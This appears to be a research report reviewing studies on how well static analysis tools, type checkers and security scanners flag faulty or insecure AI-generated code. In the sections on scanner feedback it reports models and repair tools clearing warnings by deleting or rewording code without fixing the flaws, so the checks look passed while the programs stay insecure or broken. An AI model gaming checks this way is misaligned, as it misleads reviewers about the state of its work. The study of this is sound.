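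Changes in how the code handled bad input were a better predictor. When the agent's version had altered input checks or error handling, the odds that the attempt would succeed only on the human code were 1.83 times as high. In some cases, the agent used an empty value where the human code would have raised an error. The existing tests still passed, so the difference went unnoticed until the next change depended on it. Such a substitution can leave a function's length and complexity almost unchanged.

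## How many errors in generated programs do linters and type checkers catch?

Unlike complexity metrics, linters and type checkers look for particular mistakes, which helps them find some kinds of faulty program. In one test on generated data-science code, programs with a warning from the type checker Pyright crashed up to 2.3 times as often as the average program. But many faulty programs run without crashing and compute the wrong thing, which a type checker can't detect.

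### What goes wrong in generated code

Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) reviewed 126 studies for *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* and recorded which kinds of bug each one reported. Functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, appear in 83% of the studies, syntax bugs in 48%, and system bugs, such as running out of memory, in 29%. "Stability" bugs, a group that includes poor style and unused parameters as well as crashes and slow code, appear in 59%. These are shares of studies, not of bugs, so a study that found one syntax error counts as much as one that found thousands. The mix also depends on how researchers looked for bugs. About a third of the studies used static analysis, which reports only the kinds of bug its rules cover.

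In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) counted individual cases instead. They collected 230 commits that fix faults attributed to an AI tool in the commit message and 453 exchanges in which ChatGPT had made a coding mistake, and they interviewed 20 people who program with AI tools. From these they identified 87 types of problem. Functional errors account for 38.8% of the cases. Errors that a compiler or static check would normally report, such as calls to functions that don't exist, account for about 25%.

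The true share of errors that tools can detect is probably below 25%. A case entered the data only if somebody noticed the fault and either blamed the AI or got an apology from ChatGPT. Developers notice a failed build within seconds but may not notice a wrong formula for months. Nineteen of the 20 interviewees described subtle bugs in syntactically valid code.

### Which errors a tool can see

A type checker accepts the off-by-one error in `count_passes` because the types match. It would miss the last two errors below for the same reason.

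| Error | Example | Would a type checker report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing function | `math.squareroot(9)`, when the function's name is `sqrt` | Yes |
| Wrong argument type | `math.sqrt("9")`, which passes text instead of a number | Yes |
| Wrong formula | `2 * math.pi * r` for the area of a circle | No, because the result is still a number |
| Misread requirement | `sorted(options)`, when the options should stay in their original order | No, because sorting a list is legitimate |

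The last example resembles a real case that Tufano and colleagues found, in which Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically "for no reason". In another case, Copilot updated a script to download a newer version of the security library OpenSSL, but replaced the checksum that verifies the download with an invalid one. The script would have fetched the right file and then rejected it. A type checker would not catch this error, because the valid and invalid checksums are both strings.

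Type checkers miss some errors that other static analysis could catch. Gao and colleagues reproduce a generated function, `make_a_pile`, that calls itself on every path and so never finishes. A type checker accepts it because each line has the right types, but a tool that follows the paths through the function could detect that none of them ends.

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the proportions because the researchers inspected every patch, not just those that were flagged. GPT-4o and two smaller models each had one attempt at each of 212 small tasks from eight open-source C projects, with no compiler feedback. GPT-4o got 143 wrong.

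| What was wrong with GPT-4o's patch | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 76 |
| Undeclared name, so the code doesn't compile | 29 |
| No change to the code | 15 |
| Only part of the fix | 14 |
| Deleted unrelated code | 9 |

A compiler would reject the 29 patches with undeclared names, a fifth of the total. A static analyzer might flag some of the others, but Chong and colleagues don't match its warnings to individual patches. The analyzer reported 23 possible null-pointer errors in the human developers' code and 18 in GPT-4o's.

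The projects' own tests also missed many of the wrong patches. In the seven projects with test suites, 124 of GPT-4o's patches passed, but the inspectors judged only 60 patches in those projects correct. More than half of the passing patches were therefore wrong, and they often passed because the project had no test for the relevant behaviour.

### How well type checkers predict a crash

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested type checkers on Python code generated by six models. The study used three benchmarks whose tasks require software libraries. DS-1000 has 1,000 data-science problems covering seven libraries, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 problems covering 139. Odex consists of short requests averaging 88 characters, of which the study used 550.

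The researchers compared four detectors. Mypy relies on the types the code declares, while Pyright also infers types the code leaves out. The third was a grammar they generated from the libraries' documentation. It lists the functions and arguments each library accepts and rejects any call that doesn't fit. The fourth was the language model o3-mini, which they asked whether the code would execute.

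Miranda-Pena and colleagues report that static tools detected 16% to 70% of all errors. By "error" they seem to mean a program that failed to run, since they count 2,210 programs with errors on DS-1000, which is close to the number that failed to run and about half the number that failed their tests. The rates of failure to run are therefore the base rates for calculating lift. The table gives the results for Pyright, the strongest static tool.

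| | Failed to run | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000, Claude 3 | 27% | 61% | 70% | 2.3 |
| DS-1000, GPT-3.5 | 27% | 57% | 60% | 2.1 |
| DS-1000, GPT-4 | 23% | 50% | 62% | 2.2 |
| DS-1000, Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 85% | 58% | 1.6 |
| DS-1000, Granite 3B | 66% | 95% | 55% | 1.4 |
| DS-1000, Qwen3 8B | 30% | 60% | 59% | 2.0 |
| BigCodeBench, Claude 3 | 21% | 32% | 20% | 1.5 |
| BigCodeBench, GPT-3.5 | 22% | 28% | 16% | 1.3 |
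| BigCodeBench, GPT-4 | 20% | 34% | 20% | 1.7 |
| BigCodeBench, Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 70% | 41% | 1.4 |
| BigCodeBench, Granite 3B | 39% | 62% | 30% | 1.6 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 34% | 20% | 1.4 |

Pyright was a good predictor of crashes on DS-1000, where it found more than half of them for every model. Granite's lift is low because its high crash rate limits lift to 1.5. With the same settings, Pyright was a weak predictor on BigCodeBench, where it missed about four in five crashes in the stronger models' code, and two thirds of its warnings on that code were false alarms.

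The choice of tool mattered at least as much. Mypy's lift on DS-1000 (the crash rate of programs with a warning divided by the crash rate of all programs) was between 0.7 and 1.2. GPT-4's programs with a Mypy warning crashed less often than its programs overall, so a reviewer who checked them first would have found crashes more slowly than one who checked programs in random order.

On Odex, Pyright caught 82% of GPT-4's crashes, above the range the study reports. But its precision of 43% implies that it flagged about 82% of GPT-4's programs there, so a flagged program was no more likely to crash than average (a lift of 1). Miranda-Pena and colleagues trace some of the false alarms to Python's `datetime` library, whose import style the checkers mishandled.

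The grammar never found more than 22% of the crashes. The o3-mini judge was more precise than Pyright on BigCodeBench but usually found fewer crashes. It found 11% of the crashes in GPT-4's programs, with a lift of 2.8. It did best on code from the weakest models, and on DS-1000 it found 73% of the crashes in Gemma's programs with 95% precision.

These recall figures aren't comparable to the much lower 4.5% that static detectors achieved on real bugs in human-written Java. Those bugs had survived in working projects, whereas the generated programs are first attempts that nobody had run. Any developer who ran a crashing program once would have found the fault without a type checker.

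### Counting wrong answers as well as crashes

A reviewer cares about all wrong programs, including those that run. Of every 1,000 programs that GPT-4 wrote for DS-1000, 232 failed to run and another 291 ran but failed their tests. Based on the precision and recall above, Pyright would have flagged about 288 of the 1,000, including 144 that failed to run and 144 that ran.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged programs that ran gave wrong answers. If the share was the same as for all programs that ran (38%), about 55 of them did. Counting crashes, 199 of the 288 flagged programs would then be wrong, a precision of 69%. Because 52% of all the programs were wrong, the lift would be only 1.3, down from 2.2 for crashes alone. For GPT-4 on BigCodeBench, the same calculation lowers the lift from 1.7 to 1.1. The real values could be higher if type errors tend to occur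 alongside logic errors, as Nagappan and Ball supposed for human code.

Most of the models are also old. Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations behind, and the other three are small. Newer models' code probably crashes less often on these tasks, but the study can't show whether a warning about that code is more or less likely to indicate an error than a warning about GPT-4's code.

### Invented library features

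Generated code sometimes uses a function, argument or package that doesn't exist. For example, one program passed an argument named `punctuation_pattern` to a text-processing tool that has no such option. Invented packages are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models often make up. Spracklen and colleagues, cited by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, found that GPT-4 Turbo invented packages 4% of the time and CodeLlama 7B 26% of the time.

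A type checker with an accurate description of each library should be good at catching invented library features. Pyright's recall ranged from 14% for GPT-3.5 on BigCodeBench to 85% for Claude 3 on DS-1000. The study also reports essentially 100% precision for every method, but this is probably an artifact. If the calculation included only programs known to contain an invented feature, no flag could have been a false positive.

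The researchers inspected 200 of these failures from each benchmark to find out how much static analysis could improve. They checked whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the program, whether the warning identified the real fault, and whether any static method could plausibly have found that fault.

| | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
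| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Many of the successes were luck. On Odex, about four fifths of the flagged programs had a warning about something other than the actual fault. Such warnings can still help someone choose which program to read first, but they can mislead a developer or an agent that follows them to fix the program.

Better tools could close part of the gap between the second and third columns. The checkers missed some errors because the descriptions of the libraries were vague. For example, one program passed a list of pairs to a NumPy function that accepts only a one-dimensional list, but the function's declared type doesn't specify the number of dimensions. The checkers missed other errors because a value changed type partway through the program. No static tool could have caught the failures above the ceiling, such as those that depend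 on the data the program receives.

The ceiling also reflects the study's definition of an invented feature as any failure with one of four Python error types, which includes some failures in which the model invented nothing. On Odex and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the sampled failures came from ambiguous requests, such as a prompt that says "dataset" without specifying a table or an array. Other failures involve outdated features. One of the study's examples imports `joblib` from `sklearn.externals`, which worked in older versions of scikit-learn.

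### Do better models trigger fewer warnings?

Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), who all work for Sonar, ran SonarQube on Java programs that five models wrote for 4,442 tasks in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the most tests but had more issues per passing task than OpenCoder-8B, the weakest model. Some rates in the table are calculated from the study's totals.

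| | Tests passed | Lines per task | Issues per task | Issues per passing task | Issues per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.04% | 83 | 1.63 | 2.11 | 19.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.46% | 65 | 1.48 | 2.04 | 22.82 |
| GPT-4o | 69.67% | 47 | 1.23 | 1.77 | 26.08 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.47% | 44 | 1.16 | 1.89 | 26.20 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.43% | 27 | 0.88 | 1.45 | 32.45 |

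Sabra and colleagues calculated "issues per passing task" by dividing all the issues, including those in failing programs, by an estimate of how many programs passed, so the figure doesn't measure issues in working programs alone. They had test results for only two of their three benchmarks and applied the pass rate from those two to the third.

They conclude that a model's pass rate has no correlation with the quality of its code. But in their data, the models with higher pass rates mostly had more issues per passing task, with a rank correlation of 0.9, though with only five models this could be chance. Counting issues per line reverses the order completely, so that Sonnet 4 looks cleanest and OpenCoder worst, because Sonnet 4 wrote three times as much code per task. Between 90% and 93% of each model's issues were code smells, and a long program can contain many of these and still work.

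Neither ranking shows whether a program with more issues is more likely to fail. The next table gives two invented sets of averages, both of which match the two models' real pass rates and number of issues per task.

| Average issues per program | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| First possibility, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| First possibility, OpenCoder-8B | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Second possibility, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
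| Second possibility, OpenCoder-8B | 1.0 | 0.7 |

In the first case, failing programs have about twice as many issues as passing ones, and SonarQube would be a useful guide for a reviewer. In the second, failing programs have fewer issues, so reviewing the most-flagged programs first would be a mistake. Sabra and colleagues could have distinguished the two cases by comparing each model's passing programs with its failing ones. A comparison of five models can help a team predict how many warnings it will get after switching models, but not choose which programs to review.

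### When agents run the tools themselves

Most of these experiments gave the model one attempt and no tools. Coding agents can run a compiler or linter and correct their work before anyone sees it, which should remove the errors these tools are good at finding.

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, tested 16 models on 699 small programming tasks in C. They compared a single attempt without help to a second condition in which the model received the compiler's error messages and had up to five attempts. The share of programs that compiled was 5 to 79 percentage points higher in the second condition, depending on the model. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 92.0% to 99.9%, which was all but one program. On the tasks that improved most, calls to undefined functions and similar errors fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%.

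Correctness improved much less. Kjellberg and colleagues inspected the programs that all 16 models wrote for three of the tasks, 48 programs in each condition.

| | Without compiler | With compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 10 | 18 |
| Incorrect or failed to compile | 26 | 14 |

Twelve programs left the bottom row, but the number of correct programs rose by only four. The number that compile but lack something essential rose by eight, and that fault is harder for a reviewer to notice. The sample is small, and the models are far weaker than those in current agents.

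Miranda-Pena and colleagues found a similar pattern on one benchmark but not on another. They gave o3-mini the programs that had crashed, along with Pyright's output, and asked it to repair them. For every 1,000 programs GPT-4 wrote, the repairs made 53 more run on DS-1000 and 111 more run on Odex, but only 10 more were correct on DS-1000, compared with 80 on Odex. Whether a program is correct once its crash is fixed seems to depend heavily on the task. Pyright's output may not have helped, since o3-mini did about as well on both benchmarks without it.

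Agents working without checking tools still make errors that those tools can detect. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested agents on repairing rule violations and then tried to build the results. The failed builds came from agents that had worked without a compiler. In Rust, the worst-affected language, 14% of the repairs didn't compile because the agents had called functions that don't exist or had broken the language's thread-safety rules. Such errors also reach real projects, as Liu and colleagues found undefined variables in AI-authored commits.

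Failed builds seem to cause few pull request rejections. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 21 rejections, or 6.9%, to continuing build or test failures. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), failed tests account for 50 of the 91 unmerged fixes by OpenAI Codex, and build failures are a separate category. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that, among 33,596 agent pull requests, the unmerged ones were more likely to have several failed automated checks. Maintainers can see these results and may reject a change for that reason alone, so this finding doesn't make a failed check an independent predictor of defects.

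None of these studies measured the lift of warnings left in code by an agent that can run the tool. It could be lower than before, as in Microsoft's Project D, because the agent has already fixed the obvious faults and left the false alarms. It could also be higher, if a leftover warning usually means the agent never ran the tool or couldn't solve the problem. A team can find out by recording whether the agent ran its checks and comparing how often changes with and without warnings later need fixes.

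## Do security warnings mark the insecure programs, even when models are told to remove them?

Security scanners look for flaws that an attacker could exploit, and a program with such a flaw usually still runs and passes its tests. In the most direct study of scanner warnings on generated code, working programs with a warning were about as likely to be insecure as working programs in general. When the researchers showed the models the warnings during code generation, the warnings disappeared far more often than the flaws did.

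### Three benchmarks on which scanners behave differently

Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs written by the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models. They kept only the programs that worked, then used an independent oracle to decide which were secure.

The researchers chose benchmarks on which the scanners behave very differently. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, each with both functional and security tests. Many of the flaws it tests for leave no recognizable pattern in the code, so scanners rarely flag solutions to its tasks. From BaxBench, the researchers took the 84 Python tasks that need only one file, and used real attacks to determine whether the programs were secure. The most common scanner warning on these tasks is about the network address 0.0.0.0, which the tasks require.

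Unlike SecEvalPlus, RiskyPy is designed so that scanners flag most of its solutions. Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (*RiskyPy*, 2026) had a language model invent tasks that don't mention security but combine risky activities, such as running shell commands and querying a database. They kept a task only if a small model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flagged a second model's solution. Lunghi and colleagues used a version with 73 tasks. It has no tests or attacks, so GPT-5.1 judged whether each program worked and whether an attacker could exploit it.

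### What the warnings predicted

The table covers working programs only. A program counts as flagged if either scanner gave a warning.

| | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% | 0.95 |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% | 0.99 |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 1.21 |
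| BaxBench, Qwen 14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% | 1.05 |
| BaxBench, Qwen 72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 1.11 |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 0.94 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 1.06 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% | 1.06 |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 1.05 |

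The last row shows how lift is calculated. DeepSeek wrote 211 working programs, and the judge called 96 of them insecure, so the base rate is 96 ÷ 211, or 45.5%. The scanners flagged 189 programs, of which 90 were insecure, so precision is 90 ÷ 189, or 47.6%. Lift is 47.6 ÷ 45.5, or 1.05. A reviewer who read only flagged programs would find about 5% more insecure ones than a reviewer who read the same number chosen at random.

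That number slightly understates how well the scanners did, because a tool that flags 89.6% of programs cannot have a lift above 1.12 (1 ÷ 0.896), even if it catches every flaw. The 22 programs without a warning are more informative. Only 6 (27%) were insecure, compared with 48% of the flagged programs, an odds ratio of 2.4. For the two Qwen models, the odds ratio is about 1.7. A clean report on RiskyPy may therefore be mildly reassuring, but it would let a reviewer skip only a tenth to a quarter of the programs.

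The other lifts are also less certain than they look. The highest, 1.21, is based on 12 flagged programs, 9 of them insecure. DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model attempted every task three times, so many of their programs are repeat attempts at the same problem. On BaxBench, the network-address rule probably accounts for most of the flags, so the lift of 0.94 may reflect that one unsuitable rule more than security warnings in general.

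RiskyPy's labels are another weak point. Two experienced engineers labeled the same 50 programs as secure or insecure and agreed on only 33. One called 30 of the 50 secure, and the other called 17 secure. The GPT-5.1 judge agreed with each engineer a little more often than they agreed with each other, so it is no worse than a human expert on this task. Still, random errors in the labels would pull the lift toward 1. SecEvalPlus and BaxBench avoid this problem because their labels come from running the programs.

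### Other tests of the same question

A much larger study found a similarly weak signal. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, collected 38,774 working programs, of which 14,495 failed a security test. They counted only scanner findings that concerned the kind of weakness the task was about. The scanners flagged 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. Those rates imply that about 43% of flagged programs were insecure, compared with 37% of all programs, a lift of roughly 1.1.

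Rahman and colleagues also compared programs that the same model wrote for the same task. When a model's attempts included both secure and insecure working programs, picking the one with the fewest scanner findings gave a secure program 55.7% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random pick. Asking a mid-sized language model whether each program had a vulnerability raised this to 74.2%. So the code contained signs of insecurity, most of which the scanners missed.

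The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the choice of model explained 6%. Some of the security tests also check requirements that the prompt never states, which makes failure more likely whatever the code looks like. As with complexity, a heuristic can correlate with bad programs mostly because it correlates with risky tasks.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reports a better result for the scanners. One reviewer labeled 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, and a second checked 108 of them, with very high agreement. They judged 39% of the programs vulnerable.

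| | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 52% | 54% | 1.3 |
| CodeQL | 67% | 34% | 1.7 |
| Both tools flag the program | 76% | 30% | 1.9 |

A lift of 1.9 would be useful to a reviewer. CodeQL, which follows data between functions, may be a better predictor than the pattern matchers that Lunghi and colleagues used. Requiring two tools to agree also removes some false alarms. But the oracle was different too. Reviewers who read code may object to the same visible patterns as a scanner, whereas the result of a test or attack doesn't depend on how the code looks. The reviewers labeled only the weakness that each task targeted, so some programs they labeled secure may have had other flaws. CodeQL's reported precision and recall also imply that it was right about 68% of the programs, but the study reports 61%.

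Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, show that security ratings depend heavily on the scanner. On one set of programs, CodeQL rated 99% secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. The researchers then inspected a small sample by hand and reported results for 42 programs, 21 of them vulnerable. CodeQL found 2 of the vulnerable programs, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. A language model, Llama 3.3, found all 21, but only because it flagged every program in the sample, so its warnings did not separate vulnerable programs from secure ones (a lift of 1).

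### Flaws that leave nothing to flag

Scanners miss so much partly because many flaws are omitted steps, which leave little for a rule that matches dangerous code to detect. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a function that hashes a password without first adding a random value, called a salt. The function returns a valid hash and passes its test, but an attacker can use a precomputed table to recover common passwords.

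*Beyond Static Guarantees* searched for such flaws in the 654 files that drew no warning from Bandit or Semgrep. A language model proposed weaknesses, tried to exploit them, and succeeded in 83 files (12.7%). Predictable random numbers and weak password hashing were among the flaws it confirmed most often, and neither scanner had reported those two types anywhere in the collection. Most of the confirmed flaws (88%) came from one dataset of deliberately risky programs, so the 12.7% is not an estimate for ordinary code. The same model proposed and confirmed the flaws, so it may have repeated its own mistakes.

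*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports a larger failure, with six scanners together missing 88 of 90 flaws that a mathematical solver had proved possible. Most involved C programs that request memory for n items without checking whether the size calculation overflows. The solver proves that some value of n causes an overflow, but not that an attacker could supply it. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool selected the 90 flaws, and that selection favors the tool in any comparison.

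Nearly all of these results come from models weaker than the best current ones. In Rahman and colleagues' study, between 24% and 60% of the working programs from open models were insecure, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a smaller set of 80 tasks. Lift can be much higher when the base rate is low, so scanners could be better or worse predictors for those models.

### What happened when models saw the warnings

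Lunghi and colleagues then tested whether warnings could improve the code. In their main method, Steering, Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If it gives a warning, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue. A second method, Comment, puts the warning in a code comment instead. The third, FDSP, comes from *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023) and has the model rewrite a finished program until Bandit gives no warnings. The researchers also tried FDSP with Semgrep in place of Bandit.

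These four methods and three models give 12 comparisons on RiskyPy. Each cell in the table shows two changes from unguided code, in percentage points. The first is in the share of tasks with a working program that neither scanner flags, and the second is in the share of tasks with a working program that the judge rates as secure.

| | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +25.1 / −4.1 | +47.0 / +11.9 |
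| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +28.8 / +0.5 | +12.3 / −6.8 |
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 / −4.1 | +27.9 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 | +48.4 / +9.1 |

The scanners show a statistically significant gain in all 12 comparisons, but the judge shows one in only two, both with DeepSeek. The study had 73 tasks and a noisy judge, so it could have missed some real improvements, such as the 9.1 points for DeepSeek in the last row. But the share of working, secure programs fell in seven of the 12 comparisons.

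For example, the smaller Qwen model wrote 53 working programs without feedback, of which 13 had no warnings and 23 were secure. Given feedback under FDSP with Semgrep, it wrote only 34 working programs. None of the 34 had warnings, but the number of secure programs fell to 20. A reviewer relying on the scan results would miss all 14 insecure programs.

On BaxBench, the feedback broke programs. The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but they removed the required network address in 79 of 83 cases. For DeepSeek, Steering cut the share of programs that worked from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and were secure from 38.9% to 28.6%. It also cut the share that were successfully attacked from 32.1% to 22.2%, so counting only successful attacks would have shown an improvement.

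Other methods clear warnings by deleting code. PromSec repeatedly rewrites a program and its prompt to reduce the number of Bandit findings. Dai and colleagues inspected 63 cases in which it turned a working, insecure program into a broken one with no warnings. In 92% of them, it had removed the code that caused the warning without replacing it. This sample covers only programs that PromSec broke, but it breaks programs often. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reports that CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's output secure, but only 15.5% worked and passed every security check.

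### Why a target stops being a good measure

A security warning is a useful sign of a flaw because nobody wrote the code with the warning in mind. A model that tries to remove the warning can succeed by repairing the flaw, rewriting the line so that the scanner's rule no longer matches it, or breaking the program. This is an example of Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

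In the invented example from the start of the report, 50 of 200 programs were defective and the 40 warnings had a lift of 2. Suppose an agent now clears 36 of those warnings. Of the 20 defective programs with warnings, it fixes 6, removes the warning without fixing the defect in 13, and leaves 1 unchanged.

| After the agent clears the warnings | Defective | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 1 | 3 | 4 |
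| Not warned | 43 | 153 | 196 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

Warnings have fallen by 90%, but defects by only 12%. Precision is now 25% against a base rate of 22%, so lift has dropped from 2 to about 1.1, and recall has dropped from 40% to 2%. The scanner and its rules haven't changed, but the agent's changes to the code have removed most of the information the warnings gave about defects.

Lunghi and colleagues calculated precision and recall only for code written without feedback, so their results don't show how far feedback lowers lift in practice. The smaller Qwen model's 34 warning-free programs are the extreme case, because warnings can't be used to rank programs when none of them has any.

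### Where the feedback did help

Steering raised DeepSeek's share of working, secure RiskyPy programs from 52.5% to 64.4%, even though some programs stopped working. The result depended heavily on the rule. The next table counts the programs on which each rule interrupted Steering, across all three benchmarks. "Secured" means that a working but insecure program became secure and still worked.

| What the rule flags | DeepSeek | Qwen 72B |
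|---|---|---|
| Standard XML parser | 30 secured, 2 broken, of 99 | 9 secured, 6 broken, of 99 |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | 21 secured, 0 broken, of 33 | 2 secured, 23 broken, of 63 |
| `pickle`, which can run code hidden in data | 7 secured, 2 broken, of 12 | 3 secured, 6 broken, of 14 |
| Commands passed to the system shell | 4 secured, 5 broken, of 45 | 1 secured, 3 broken, of 48 |
| Network address 0.0.0.0 | 0 secured, 18 broken, of 78 | 0 secured, 13 broken, of 82 |

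Lunghi and colleagues conclude that rules work best when the fix is local. The XML warning is the clearest case, because the model only has to swap one parser for a safer one with the same functions, and no other rule helped more than one model. But DeepSeek did even better on `eval`, which usually takes a larger rewrite. A capable model can apparently handle some difficult fixes, while a weaker one removes the dangerous call and fails to rebuild the program around it. The two Qwen models behaved much alike, so size alone didn't help.

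The table understates the damage Steering did, because the researchers' definitions put a program that was already secure into a "did nothing" category even if Steering then broke it.

It is also unclear how much of DeepSeek's gain came from the warnings. Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own code without a scanner, raised the share of working, secure programs by 11.0 points, almost as much as Steering's 11.9. Self-Refine used 18.3 times as many output tokens as unguided generation, compared with 1.7 times for Steering, so the scanner's main advantage may have been saving tokens. Steering also supplied advice that another language model had written in advance for each rule. When Comment gave DeepSeek only the warning, the share of working, secure programs fell.

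A simple reminder to "follow security best practices" might work as well. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) cites BaxBench results in which this instruction raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure from 56% to 66%, with almost no loss of working programs. Lunghi and colleagues did not test such a reminder.

### An earlier success and how it was measured

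In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (August 2025), Blyth, Licorish and colleagues gave GPT-4o 470 Python tasks and up to ten rounds of feedback from Bandit and Pylint. The share of programs with security issues fell from over 40% to about 13%.

Bandit supplied both the feedback and the security score. The system accepted a new version only if its overall score was at least as good as the old version's, and security warnings had the largest weights in that score. A large drop in Bandit warnings was therefore expected, whether or not the code became harder to attack. Lunghi and colleagues' 12 comparisons show how misleading this kind of score can be.

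Blyth and colleagues did use one independent measure, the benchmark's functional tests. The share of programs that passed rose by about 10 percentage points, to between 47% and 48%. The models also received the errors from failed tests, so the improvement may not have come from the scanners' warnings. For programs that kept failing, the system chose whichever version had the less serious warnings.

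The paper's own example of a successful fix shows the danger. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a database table, and Bandit warned that inserting the table's name into the query could let an attacker change the query. The model replaced the name with a placeholder:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

Placeholders are the standard defense against this attack, but SQLite, the database in the example, accepts them only for values, not for table names. The new query is therefore a syntax error, and the function prints an error message and returns nothing for every table. The change does remove the vulnerability, and Blyth and colleagues count the issue as resolved.

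Chenail-Larcher and colleagues tested a simpler Bandit repair step on two small models and also counted how many programs worked. The share of programs without Bandit findings rose from 10% to 53% for one model and from 5% to 59% for the other, while the share that worked roughly halved. The share that both worked and had no Bandit findings still rose, from 3% to 18% and from 2% to 26%. These totals again rely on Bandit to measure security. Semgrep also reported fewer problems, but it is not a fully independent check because, as Lunghi and colleagues point out, the two tools share rules for the most common patterns.

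### The missing comparison with human code

None of this shows that security warnings predict flaws less well in machine-written code than in human code. No published study appears to have run the same scanners and the same oracle on both. Cotroneo and colleagues ran Semgrep on both but counted its warnings as vulnerabilities, so their results can't be used to check whether the warnings were right. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) also compares security findings in the two kinds of code, and notes that security benchmarks typically lack a matched human baseline.

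The limited evidence on human-written code suggests that scanners may never have been good predictors. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Command Injection Vulnerability Analysis in Python* (2025) tested Bandit on 190 functions that might let an attacker run system commands, all from popular open-source projects. Bandit flagged 186 of them, so its lift was at most 1.02. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 security analyzers and found that only 11.8% claimed to have detected even one exploitable vulnerability. According to the survey, the analyzers' accuracy is hard to measure because real systems lack reliable labels.

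BaxBench could supply those labels, because its attacks work on any server that meets the specification. Developers could write the same 84 Python applications, and researchers could then run the same scanners and attacks on the developers' and the models' versions. The researchers would first need to drop the network-address rule, because its false alarms would hide any difference between the two sets.

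## Do the heuristics foretell which merged agent changes will cause trouble?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether the classic heuristics identify the agent-written changes that later cause trouble in real projects. Several studies have followed agents' changes after maintainers merged them, but they report warnings and outcomes as separate averages for each agent, and those averages show no clear link. In the closest thing to a direct test, a file's size and recent history were better than the words in its code at predicting whether developers would change it again.

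### Smell rates and revert rates for five agents

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured both smells and outcomes for 37,623 GitHub pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027 in 810 repositories where agents also worked.

Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests for smells, meaning text patterns that suggest a security weakness, such as a password written into the code. Kraishan used reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change, as the sign of failure. A merged pull request counted as reverted if, within 90 days, a commit with revert wording in its message touched the file the pull request had changed most.

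| | Contained a security smell | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2.5% | 6.1% |
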